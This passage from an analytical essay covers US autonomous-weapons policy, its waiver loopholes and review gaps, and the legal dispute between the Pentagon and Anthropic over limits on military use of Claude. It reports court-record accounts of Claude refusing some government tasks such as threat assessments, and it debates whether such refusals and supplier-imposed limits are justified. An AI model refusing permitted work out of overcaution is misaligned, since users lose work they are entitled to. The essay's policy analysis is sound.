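The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. A commander who sends the tank-hunting drone over a certain valley for six hours may have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody approves the attack on each tank.

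CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Officials do use it in public, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes one promising that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The promise describes current practice, but the directive doesn't oblige the Pentagon to keep it. The same report says the Pentagon revised targeting guidance in April 2026 without announcing it, and that the new text envisages systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them.

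### Waivers for urgent need

Any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need. A waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole.

The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the officials to hold the missed review later. A weapon that the Pentagon fields under a waiver could therefore stay in use for years without the review, unless the Deputy Secretary sets an end date. By contrast, European police who start live facial recognition in an emergency must request approval within 24 hours. A law for the 2026 fiscal year does require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

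Civilian agencies can also waive AI rules. White House memorandum M-25-21 covers their high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its own AI policy, including bans on particular uses. The officer must document the technical and operational reasons and can't use the waiver to override the law or governmentwide policy.

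Written reasons give an auditor something to check, and notice to Congress informs people outside the department. But the public can count waivers only if someone publishes them.

### What the missing record can and cannot show

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to discuss particular weapons. One told a reporter that the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. No published figures show how many weapons the officials have approved,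 refused or sent back for changes, or how many waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted.

The 2019 statement doesn't prove the review was useless. The simplest explanation is that nobody had a qualifying weapon ready for formal development. Engineers may also have left target selection to an operator to avoid the review, in which case the rule changed their designs without anyone refusing a request. But the services may have interpreted the exemptions generously. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without the records of which weapons the services declared exempt.

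Congress is in a better position because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could also publish yearly totals of requests, refusals, waivers and exemptions without naming any weapon.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a partial view of the staffing and monitoring behind such checks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises it. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps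 teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

The GAO asked about those guidelines rather than Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, approvers can't verify that monitoring is in place if a project's own team doesn't know whether the project will be monitored.

### Pressure to approve faster

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

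The reporting on the memo doesn't mention a similar requirement to explain approvals. If approvers don't have to write an explanation, an official deciding on a doubtful request has a reason to approve it. But the memo should produce a central record of refusals, which the FBI's Deputy Director never had. The memo covers a narrow class of equipment, some of which is probably exempt from senior review.

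President Trump has also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, including autonomous weapons firing on American troops. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon must explain any change to Congress within 30 days, so the defence committees may know more.

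### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Details of the negotiations come mainly from the company's own court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

| Date | Event |
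|---|---|
| March 2025 | Pentagon starts using Anthropic's model Claude under a usage policy for government customers |
| September 2025 | Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses"; Anthropic agrees to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth publicly accuse Anthropic of endangering national security |
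| 4 March 2026 | Hegseth sends notices designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| August 2026 | Federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation |
| 25 September 2026 | Appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |
| 18 November 2026 | Government urges the full court to refuse |

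Trump also tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The narrower September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other agencies can still use Claude under this ruling. The latest public step in the case is the government's November filing, reported in Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

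The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, explains that the law in the San Francisco case focuses on adversaries and malicious conduct, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system. The San Francisco judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motive didn't matter. The dissenting judge thought her colleagues had read "manipulate" too broadly.

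Neither court had to decide whether a supplier ought to limit military uses of its product.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Voters can't remove the executives of an AI company. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

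The court record gives some support to the concern about reliability. According to PJ Media, the record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. These tasks aren't obviously mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the refusals probably came from Claude's general safety training rather than the two disputed limits. An analyst who urgently needs a threat assessment has the same problem whatever the cause of the refusal, but dropping the two limits wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. The Pentagon could better address such refusals by testing the model before relying on it.

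"Veto" is also too strong a word if the Pentagon can buy another model. Anthropic could withhold Claude from an operation but couldn't forbid the operation. The word fits better once Claude is built into systems that would take months to replace, because a refusal might then stop the work.

### The case against a limit that only the user enforces

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Its limit on weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

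Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's lawyers would decide what counts as lawful, at least until a court disagreed. The risk is that they would read the law too leniently, as a court found the FBI had done with its own search rules. If the Pentagon promised a supplier that it would follow the directive, that would bind it even less than a promise to follow the law, because the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews and the department can rewrite the directive.

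The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. If that is true, Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare wasn't blocking anything the Pentagon was doing at the time, and the dispute was over future uses and who would decide on them. The Pentagon had a fair reason to want that settled before a war rather than during one.

Letting the supplier approve exceptions case by case would be a bad compromise for both sides. If a commander wanted to use Claude to control interceptors during a missile attack, she would have minutes to reach an executive at the supplier. He probably couldn't see the classified evidence and would be afraid of causing deaths by refusing, so his consent would almost certainly be a formality.

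A limit that both sides agree on before the contract starts avoids this problem, because commanders can plan around it. Anthropic has the better argument for being allowed to state in advance what it won't sell, though the Pentagon's argument against letting a supplier approve each use is also the stronger one. The Pentagon can reasonably respond by buying elsewhere. Barring other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work goes further, because it makes any supplier that keeps such a limit stand to lose more business.

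Congress could write limits into law that would apply whichever supplier the department used, and the department could waive them only if the law allowed it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved such rules, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

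A supplier can enforce a contractual limit only if it finds out when the customer breaks it. OpenAI can usually check its own logs to see how commercial customers use its cyber models, but on a classified network, the Pentagon decides who may see the prompts, answers and logs. Unless the Pentagon gives some of the supplier's staff security clearance and access to those records, the supplier would probably learn of a forbidden use only from a leak or a news report.

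Training a model to refuse certain requests depends less on the user's cooperation than any other limit, because it works even if the supplier cannot see how the model is used. It is also the limit that worries the user most. The majority judges noted that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and they treated this as a reason for the Pentagon's concern.

The model has information only about the part of a task it is given. An analyst might ask Claude to sort 500 vehicles in drone footage by type, and a different program might then send armed drones after every lorry on the list. Claude would have had no reason to refuse, because sorting vehicles is ordinary analysis.

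NSPM-11 makes it harder for a supplier to add limits after delivery. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, describes restrictions on a supplier disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that a supplier would need federal approval before disabling or degrading a critical system. Anthropic, by contrast, had wanted to limit what the government could do.

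The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy. Officials can waive this requirement for up to a year and must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 doesn't require waivers of weapons reviews to have an expiry date.

An outside auditor with clearance could check whether a limit was being followed without giving the supplier access to military secrets. The contract could, for instance, let the GAO compare a sample of Claude's logs with the agreed exclusions and publish the number of breaches. To detect a breach in the case of the sorted lorries, the auditor would also need the drone program's records of how it used the list.
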